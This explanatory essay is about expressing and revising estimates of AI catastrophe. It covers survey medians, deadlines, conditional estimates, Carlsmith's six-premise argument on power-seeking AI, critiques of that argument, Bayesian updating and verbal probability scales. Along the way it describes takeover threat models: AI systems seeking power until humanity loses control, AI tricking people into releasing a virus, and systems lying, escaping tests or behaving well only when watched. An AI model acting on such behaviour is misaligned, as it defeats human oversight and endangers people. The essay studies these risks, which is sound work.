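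LEAP asked its experts about the same event with several deadlines. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave a 1% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Two people who quoted the first and last figures without their deadlines could seem to disagree by a factor of ten, even though they were citing the same experts.

### Through what cause

If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, whether the deaths count as an AI catastrophe depends on how much AI has to contribute. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that one caused by AI would. In their written reasons, some said AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others saw large risks that don't involve AI. People who expect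 the same disasters may therefore disagree about AI risk because they disagree about which disasters to blame on AI.

It is also wrong to add estimates for risks whose causes overlap. Saeri and colleagues listed "weapons and cyberattacks", where people use AI as a tool, separately from "dangerous capabilities", where harm could come from misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. They note that an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both. The panel gave these two risks 21.0% and 21.5%, but adding them to get a 42.5% chance of at least one would count any overlap twice.

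The panel never estimated the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would turn catastrophic, so NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* was wrong to report the study as giving a 10% chance for AI as a whole. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for all of them, the chance might be barely higher than the largest figure for a single risk, 21.5%.

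Naming a cause also gives critics something to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Humanity's survival could not refute a 10% estimate of extinction, but experiments can provide evidence against a a specific way it could happen. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project can easily imagine a smarter AI system tricking someone into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such a project would more likely fail, because one wrong step would ruin it. Researchers can run harmless experiments on how much AI helps people with difficult laboratory work, and the results should lead at least one of the two men to change his estimate of how likely such a plot is to succeed.

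### If this, then that

A conditional estimate is the probability that one event happens if another does. The title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) states the condition more fully, as labs building superhuman AI with present methods. A reader could be 95% sure of the claim and still expect humanity to survive. If she thought there was a 40% chance that labs would build such an AI this way by 2100, that route would add 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 percentage points, to her estimate of extinction.

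An overall estimate is the sum of the conditional estimates, each multiplied by the probability of its condition. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI by 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 would depend on the chance of rapid progress as follows.

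| Chance of rapid progress | Calculation | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% | 6.0% |
| 75% | 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% | 8.0% |

Two people can therefore accept both of LEAP's figures and still differ, one estimating 2.8% and the other 8%, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Arguing about how dangerous advanced AI is would not bring their estimates closer.

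The slow and rapid scenarios leave out intermediate cases, such as AI that outperforms people at desk work but can't repair a boiler. Suppose the chances are 30% for slow progress, 25% for rapid and 45% for something in the middle. The overall estimate is then 4.0% if the middle is as safe as the slow scenario, and 7.6% if it is as dangerous as the rapid one. The risk figures for the slow and rapid scenarios are also separate medians, so their weighted sum may not match any one forecaster's estimate of the overall risk, or the median of those estimates.

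Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by eight percentage points. In a world where AI advances very fast by 2030, companies probably also compete harder and governments regulate less. A policy that slowed progress might not change those things, or it might change them more than it changed the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that comparing the scenarios helps it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

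### If nothing more is done

The most important condition is often how people respond to the danger. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for two sets of estimates. For "business as usual", experts assumed that companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. For "pragmatic mitigations", they assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With these efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. The researchers described the efforts only briefly to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

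An all-things-considered estimate would also have to include the chance that people act, which neither figure does. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, while someone sure that governments would do nothing would put it at 21.5%.

If speakers don't say which kind of estimate they mean, listeners can draw the wrong conclusion about policy. Suppose Ana thinks that AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone if nobody slows it down and no chance if governments do, and she is 95% sure they will. Her all-things-considered estimate is 3%. Ben thinks the risk is 10% whatever governments do. A listener who hears only "3%" and "10%" would take Ben for the stronger supporter of slowing AI down, even though Ana thinks a slowdown would eliminate a 60% risk and Ben thinks it would make no difference.

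Publishing an all-things-considered estimate can also change it. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20% if governments do nothing more and 5% if they act, and that there is a 30% chance they will act. Her overall estimate is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20%, or 15.5%. If publishing it alarms the public and raises the chance of action to 70%, the overall risk falls to 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 20%, or 9.5%. Her first estimate was not wrong if it was honest. The absence of a catastrophe would not prove that she exaggerated, as critics may later claim, because survival was already the likely outcome and the precautions made it likelier.

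Small disasters can act as warnings too, and some of LEAP's forecasters expected them to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A prediction can also make things worse. If a president announces that a rival country will never agree to slow down, that country has reason to expect no cooperation and therefore to offer none.

The expert can publish the 20% and the 5% separately. Neither depends on how likely governments are to act, so she won't have to revise them if her warning persuades governments to act. For anyone who wants the overall figure, she can add a dated estimate of the chance of action.

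### How the wording changes the answer

Even with the event and deadline fixed, answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. As part of the XPT research, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

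Because the examples and the format changed together, we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. Part of the explanation is probably that people think of percentages in whole numbers. Someone who regards extinction as extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning one chance in a hundred or in twenty. Many respondents may also have had no settled belief for either format to reveal. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect surprised the team. He thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's experts, because most already had views on the subject, and for its superforecasters, because they are more used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but he offered no test of it.

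Wording affects experts' answers too. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when two milestones would become at least as likely as not. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the answer was 2042 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The definitions make this 56-year gap hard to justify, because both questions ask when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, not when employers will adopt them. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The second milestone should therefore arrive no later than the first.

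The survey's researchers could not fully explain the difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same kind of difference in the 2023 survey, where the dates were 2047 and 2116. Anyone who bases an estimate of catastrophe on a date for advanced AI should therefore say which milestone the date refers to, and ideally repeat the estimate with the other milestone's date to see how much the result changes.

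Some changes of wording matter much less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three versions of the 2023 question about extinction or similar outcomes had a median answer of 5%, and a fourth had a median of 10%. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so similar medians can hide some variation. But these differences are much smaller than the drop in the public's answers, which suggests that a large survey of researchers can at least distinguish a 5% worry from a one-in-a-million worry.

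### Is "p(doom)" worth using?

Critics of the term "p(doom)" argue that it is vague but looks exact. One person might expect AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people alive for study, and report a p(doom) of roughly zero because the species survives. Another might count a slow loss of human influence in which nobody dies. Some people have the next five or ten years in mind, and others the whole century. People may average these numbers as if they answered the same question, which they wouldn't do with a vaguer statement such as "I'm worried about AI". The critics also object that a single unconditional number makes the future sound as if it doesn't depend on what we decide.

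The usual reply is that a speaker can solve most of this by saying in one sentence what she means by doom and by when. Defining the question can also help people find out why they disagree. One participant in the XPT found months of argument over such a question frustrating, but learned from it that the main dispute was whether AI would transform the world this century at all. Forecasting also need not be fatalistic. People can forecast what they and others will probably do and still try to change the outcome, just as a football captain can expect to lose and still try to win.

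Defenders add that even a rough answer is useful when opinions are very far apart. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, which probably explains much of their disagreement about policy. That is a fair point, but the example of the few thousand survivors shows that a different definition alone could produce a gap that large. An undefined p(doom) is good enough to start a conversation, but not for a table, an average or a decision. Those need a defined version, which is also better than refusing to give any number.

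### A checklist

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and that it could come "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The right-hand column of the table shows one way to make a statement like this precise. The details are invented, and Christiano may have meant something else.

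| Question | What the statement leaves open | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to happen? | How much harm is catastrophic, and how anyone would know that the loss is irreversible | AI systems cause at least a million deaths, and governments try for a year to shut them down and fail |
| By when? | Whether "very near term" means months or years | The year of failed attempts ends by 31 December 2029 |
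| Through what cause? | Whether it includes systems that people deliberately set loose | The systems act against the wishes of everyone who built or ran them |
| On what assumptions? | Whether companies and governments respond | They keep their present safeguards and add none |
| How likely? | What "meaningful" means as a number | 5% |
| As of when? | Nothing, if the listener knows the date of the remark | September 2026 |

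People could observe a year of failed attempts, and it is close to what "irreversible" is meant to convey, though it doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. A researcher who accepted these answers could say, "As of September 2026, I think there is a 5% chance of this by the end of 2029 if nobody adds safeguards, and a 1% chance if governments require much stronger ones. I think there is a one-in-four chance that governments will require them, so my overall estimate is 4%."

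## Working out an estimate and revising it

After fixing the event, the deadline and the conditions, an expert can estimate the probability by splitting the argument for catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which people build AI systems that seek power and then lose control of them. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance at about 5%.

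### From six premises to one number

Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each credence in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

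| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
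| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is a forecast of AI progress that Carlsmith does not defend in detail, and he invites readers to substitute their own. For the third premise, he reasons that developers can't directly choose a system's objectives with present methods, but that testing should catch many problems and a company that releases a dangerous system risks lawsuits and a public backlash. His estimate for the fifth premise is well below 100% because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered that much damage might still get the problem under control. He admits he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

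An expert can use the right-hand column to check her numbers as she goes. If she accepts the first four credences, she must also accept at least a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI will do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. If that seems far too high or low to her, she should change one of the four before she trusts the final estimate.

Carlsmith calls his estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", and says its premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He gives numbers anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" would tell readers less and make it harder to see where they disagree with him. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, people might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

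### How much the answer moves

Few people could say whether their credence in a premise like these is 40% or 50%. If we raise all six of Carlsmith's credences by ten points, capping the last at 100%, their product is 12.7%. If we lower them all by ten points, it is 1.6%. So changes that are hard to notice in any one premise can multiply the final estimate by about two and a half or cut it to about a third.

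When Carlsmith tried this himself with low-end and high-end figures for each premise, he got an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

The error in the product depends on whether the errors in the premises go in the same direction. If each of six credences is too low by a factor of 1.2, the product is too low by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about 3. If errors of that size are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of only about 1.6. Someone who is generally too gloomy or too cheerful about AI will make errors in the same direction, so it is safer to assume the larger error.

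A ten-point change also affects the total more when the credence is low. Raising the third premise from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, to 6.4%, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth, to 5.8%. An expert with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the premises she finds least likely.

A product of probabilities like this is too imprecise to distinguish 4% from 6%, but it can distinguish someone who gives the premises roughly the same probabilities as Carlsmith from someone who thinks one of them is almost certainly false.

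### What other people made of the premises

Twelve reviewers published their own estimates for the argument, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask superforecasters about the premises. The superforecasters gave their final answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
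| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave higher odds than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems. Multiplying their figures for the first three premises by his for the last three gives about 10%. Their own total is lower because they expected people to contain the damage. The sixth premise is largely a moral question about how bad a future without human control would be, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much with that.

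Another critic, Thorstad, rejects an earlier part of the argument. The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough for the argument to work. In his earlier review of the six premises, he put the third at 0.1%, which was the main reason his total was as low as 0.00002%.

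A reader who agrees with Thorstad about these defences should lower her credence in the third premise. But a claim can be true even if nobody has made a good case for it. To go as low as 0.1%, she would need positive reasons to think that safe systems won't be much harder to build.

### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this method tends to underestimate risk, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares considers an expert who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step. If she gives each step about 50%, she will get 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

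Experts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose nobody knows whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and each is 50% likely. If it is hard, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, so an expert who forgets the earlier steps would calculate 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely, so the expert's credences for the four steps should be 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%.

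Several people have produced both a product and a direct estimate, so we can see how far apart the two methods are.

| Who | Product of the six steps | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three steps |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster | 44% | 65%, overall view |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1%, overall view |
| Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher | 0.4% | About 2%, what he would have guessed beforehand |

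All four differences are in the direction Soares predicts. The superforecasters' gap may exist partly because the six figures are separate medians. The table also can't show which method is more accurate, because the direct estimates may be too high.

Carlsmith replies that some conclusions do depend on many things. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the steps and get a tiny number. He thinks an argument should be split where its real uncertainties are. A version with fewer steps isn't automatically more reliable, because it may leave unstated other things that have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his own argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the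 original six premises.

Carlsmith also reversed the premises to estimate the chance that humanity avoids this catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares objects that this doesn't test for the bias, because humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails, so moderate probabilities will always make survival look nearly certain. He thinks a better test is an argument in which survival requires several conditions to hold at once. His example, which uses made-up numbers, requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), giving a 22.5% chance of survival.

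Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all three are necessary, and a 90% chance of survival if they aren't. The overall chance of survival is then 0.6 × 22.5% + 0.4 × 90%, or 49.5%. An expert who tries both kinds of argument may get a 5% chance of catastrophe from one and 50% from the other. She can't believe both, so she has to find the step where they conflict, which is more useful than choosing a number of steps in advance.

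### Vivid stories and base rates

Detail can also make an estimate too high. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A detailed account of how AI takes over could have the same effect. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps protects against this mistake, because each added detail can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

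Carlsmith has similar doubts about his own argument. It seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that most visions of this kind turn out to be wrong. He also notes that he discusses AI mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom worry about it. He tried to allow for both points in his credences, but says he did so only "hazily".

A forecaster who distrusts stories can start from a base rate instead. If something has happened in none of *n* similar cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), according to a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If she counts 50 technologies that transformed society, none of which permanently took power from humanity, the rule gives 1 in 52, or 1.9%. If she counts 500 important inventions, it gives 0.2%.

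The choice of reference class therefore matters a lot here too, and both counts leave out what makes AI different from earlier technologies. The causal story accounts for those differences, but it depends on her imagining the right sequence of events. She can make both estimates and then try to explain the difference. If she gets 1.9% from the base rate and 5.1% from the six premises, she should be able to say which facts about AI make it more than twice as dangerous as a typical transformative technology. If she can't, she should move the second estimate towards the first.

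### When each step is uncertain

An expert who puts a step at 40% may think anything from 10% to 70% is defensible. A health economist explored how this kind of uncertainty affects the overall estimate in an entry for an essay contest on AI risk. The economist surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

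Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The geometric mean, calculated from the odds, was about 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) was around 15%. We also got 1.6% by lowering Carlsmith's credences, but that is a coincidence.

Most results were low because a high answer on one step can't make up for a low answer on another. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% cuts this to 1.3%, while one of 100% leaves it at 13%. The economist concluded that the risk is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high.

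That may be true, but critics argue that anyone making a decision should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose two factories make the same pill. Pills from one factory kill 0.1% of the people who take them, and pills from the other kill 10%, but they look identical. The geometric mean of these two risks is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If 2,000 people each take a pill and half get theirs from each factory, about 1 person will die in the first group and 100 in the second. That is 101 deaths out of 2,000, or 5.05%. A person who doesn't know where her pill came from should therefore treat the risk as 5.05%, even though the middle of the range on a multiplicative scale is much lower. (How to combine the views of different people is a separate problem.)

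The random mixing may also make the results too low. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps 20% and a pessimist gives each 80%. Their own totals are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. If a computer mixes their answers, the four possible totals are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%, which average only 25%. Mixing removes the connection between the steps, so it builds in the mistake that Soares warns about.

The spread of results is still useful for deciding what to study. In the economist's analysis, low-risk and high-risk results differed most clearly on a few steps, including whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to overcome humanity. Better evidence on that step would do much more to show whether the risk is low or high than better evidence on whether companies have an incentive to build such systems.

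### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

All these calculations assume that the argument is basically sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for the chance that it isn't, with particle accelerators as one of their main examples. Physicists had argued that the risk of an accelerator destroying the Earth was extremely small, but the chance that a scientific argument contains an error may be much larger than the risk it is meant to rule out. Their correction is:

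P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an expert gets 5.1% from the six premises and thinks there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound. If it isn't, she falls back on the base rate of 1.9%. Her corrected estimate is 0.7 × 5.1% + 0.3 × 1.9%, or 4.1%. If she thinks a flawed argument would more likely mean she had overlooked other dangers, she might use 20% instead of 1.9%, which would make the corrected estimate 9.6%. The correction can move a moderate estimate in either direction, but usually not very far.

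The chance of a mistake in the reasoning matters much more for very small estimates. Thorstad got 0.00002%, or about one in five million. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the reasoning behind this figure is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't. The corrected estimate is 0.99 × 0.00002% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.01%, which is 500 times higher. Almost all of the corrected estimate comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. To justify an estimate as low as one in five million, a person would have to be extraordinarily confident in her reasoning or think that the risk was tiny even if her reasoning was wrong.

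No formula gives the fallback figure, and two people can reasonably choose different ones. The expert should avoid counting the same doubt twice. If she has already lowered her credence in a premise because she doesn't fully trust the reasoning for it, the correction should cover only other mistakes, such as an overlooked route to catastrophe or a confused definition.

### Revising the number

When new evidence arrives, the expert can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to revise the estimate. The rule is easiest to apply when the estimate is expressed as odds.

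1. She turns her credence into odds. If it is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9.
2. She judges how much likelier the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Say it would be three times likelier.
3. She multiplies the first number in the odds by three, which gives 3 to 9.
4. She turns the odds back into a credence. 3 ÷ (3 + 9) is 25%.

Someone who started at 0.4%, the product that Garfinkel got, has odds of 4 to 996. The same evidence triples those odds to 12 to 996, or about 1.2%. So two people can agree completely about how strong the evidence is and still have estimates that differ by a factor of about 20. Five independent pieces of evidence this strong would bring the second person from 0.4% to about 49%, and the same five would bring the first person to 96%.

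An expert with a structured argument may find it easier to revise one premise at a time than to judge how an event changes the probability of the whole catastrophe. Carlsmith expects that fairly weak AI systems will give warnings before strong ones become dangerous, for example by lying to people or escaping from a test environment. Suppose a serious incident like this persuades the expert that safe systems are hard to build, and she raises the probability of the third premise from 40% to 60%. If nothing else changes, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. But the incident might also frighten governments into taking precautions. If she therefore lowers the fifth premise from 40% to 30%, the total is 5.8%, only slightly higher than before the incident.

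Soares would not lower his probability for the fifth premise. He expects people to waste any warning they get, and notes that the COVID pandemic didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing, but he thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme response, and he cites the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The two men could therefore see the same incident and revise their overall estimates by different amounts, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

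Carlsmith also warns that more capable systems may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. An expert who agrees should not lower her estimate much when capable systems behave well in tests.

In May 2022, about a year after releasing his report, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. To go from 5% to 10% by Bayes' rule, he would have needed evidence about twice as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. He didn't say in the note what that evidence was or which of his premises' probabilities had changed. Faster AI progress alone wouldn't explain the rise, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product of the six probabilities only to 7.9%. He must also have changed his probability for another premise or his allowance for other scenarios. Since his central estimate already varied between 1% and 10%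 with his mood, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from new information.

He could have avoided this problem by giving new credences for all six premises. An expert can do even better by saying in advance what would change her mind. Suppose independent researchers plan to test by 2028 whether current training methods stop AI systems from seeking power when nobody is watching. She now gives the third premise 40%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the methods will fail the test. She could publish a commitment like this:

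| Result of the test | Chance of this result | Third premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods fail | 30% | 54% | 6.9% |
| The methods work | 70% | 34% | 4.4% |

Her two possible future credences have to average to her present one, and they do, since 0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 34% is 40%. If she would raise her estimate after a failure but leave it at 40% after a success, her numbers would be inconsistent. The same rule applies to other people's opinions. When the superforecasters' 1% came out, Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little, because he recognised that a high figure from them would have raised it. If an expert expects her estimate to be higher next year, on average over everything she might learn, she should raise it now.

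## Stating the estimate in words, numbers and ranges

An expert who has settled on an estimate still has to decide how to word it. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's 5.1%, and knows that ten-point changes to his premises could lower it to 1.6% or raise it to 12.7%. She could truthfully report this in at least five ways.

| Form | Example | What a listener learns | What a listener can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
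| Verbal term | "Very unlikely" | She doesn't expect it to happen | Whether she means 10% or one in a million |
| Point value | "About 5%" | Her best single figure | How easily she would change it |
| Bound | "Over 1%" | The lowest figure she would accept | Whether she means 2% or 50% |
| Range | "2% to 13%" | Roughly which figures she takes seriously | Which figure she would act on, and where the limits come from |
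| Order of magnitude | "Nearer one in ten than one in a hundred" | The rough size of the risk | Whether she has since moved from 5% to 8% |

Upper bounds usually leave a wider range of possible estimates, in relative terms, than lower bounds do. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%, but his actual estimate can be at most ten times the 10% he stated. "Under 1%" could mean 0.9% or one in a million, which differ by a factor of 9,000.

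A range needs an explanation because it can mean several things. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% reflected his changing mood, while his 1% to 40% came from trying low and high figures for each premise. A range can also show how estimates vary within a group. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, though any one of them might have had a much narrower range in mind. A range without a central figure can mislead. A listener who heard only "1% to 40%" might take the midpoint, 20.5%, which is about four times Carlsmith's estimate.

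### Verbal scales

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

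He and a colleague tried to fix this with a chart that gave each phrase a numerical meaning. They cut the chart from 11 phrases to five because they decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They kept the word "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were not to strengthen or weaken it with phrases such as "serious possibility" or "just possible". Kent met enough resistance that he gave up on a shared vocabulary.

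In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to an article published by the CIA. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law requiring checks on how well analysts express uncertainty. That law led to the first version of the directive ICD 203 in 2007, according to the National Intelligence University. The later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%).

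The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a different scale. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "unlikely" as 0–33%, "very unlikely" as 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–1%. The bands overlap, so anything very unlikely is also unlikely. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the panel had not updated this system since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

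The table shows which term each scale offers for the same probability.

| Probability | Kent's chart | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | No term (the lowest band is 2–12%) | No term (the lowest band is 1–5%) | Exceptionally unlikely, or very unlikely |
| 9% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 15% | No term (a gap between bands) | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |

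An IPCC author could call both 0.4% and 9% "very unlikely", though the second is more than 22 times the first. A careful author would use "exceptionally unlikely" for 0.4%, but that term also covers Thorstad's 0.00002%, which is 20,000 times lower. Most of the dispute about AI extinction is over probabilities at the bottom of these scales, where there are few terms or none. On Kent's chart, even Hinton's 10% counts as "almost certainly not", though he did not want people to hear it that way.

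An expert can avoid this by writing the number next to the word. For anything below 1%, it may also help to give the odds, as in "0.4%, or 1 in 250".

### How people understand the terms

Official definitions work only if readers follow them. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible", the word Kent wanted the strictest rule for.

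The public uses some terms more loosely than the IPCC does. The IPCC defines "very likely" as 90–100%. When researchers built a scale from the answers of American adults, 347 of whom were asked about that phrase, it covered 65–100% by one method and 75–100% by another. If people interpret "very unlikely" just as loosely, some listeners could think of 25% when an expert uses it for a 0.4% risk.

She may not notice, either. Research on verbal probabilities has found that people's sense of whether they have been understood is unrelated to whether they have been. Kent's board had approved months of estimates before he discovered the problem.

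The choice between two phrases for the same probability can also matter. "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" directs it to the event happening. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about a low-probability outcome when it was described with a negative term such as "unlikely". According to Euronews (2025), Juanchich links this to everyday conversation, where people use such phrases to express disagreement or doubt.

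That finding applies only partly to AI. If climate scientists agree that an outcome has a 10% chance, a reader who takes "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement is mistaken. AI experts do disagree about extinction, so a reader who drew the same inference would be right that they disagree, but wrong to infer it from the word "unlikely".

Wording can also affect what people do. In a role-playing experiment, participants who read positive phrases skipped necessary precautions less often than those who read negative ones. They also trusted the positive phrases more, although they considered the negative ones more useful for making decisions. The effect on caution could well appear with AI, because it depends on how people respond to language and not on whether anyone can test the estimate. But the experimenters knew which precautions were necessary. Nobody knows that for AI, so an expert can't use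 the experiment to determine which phrase would lead to better decisions.

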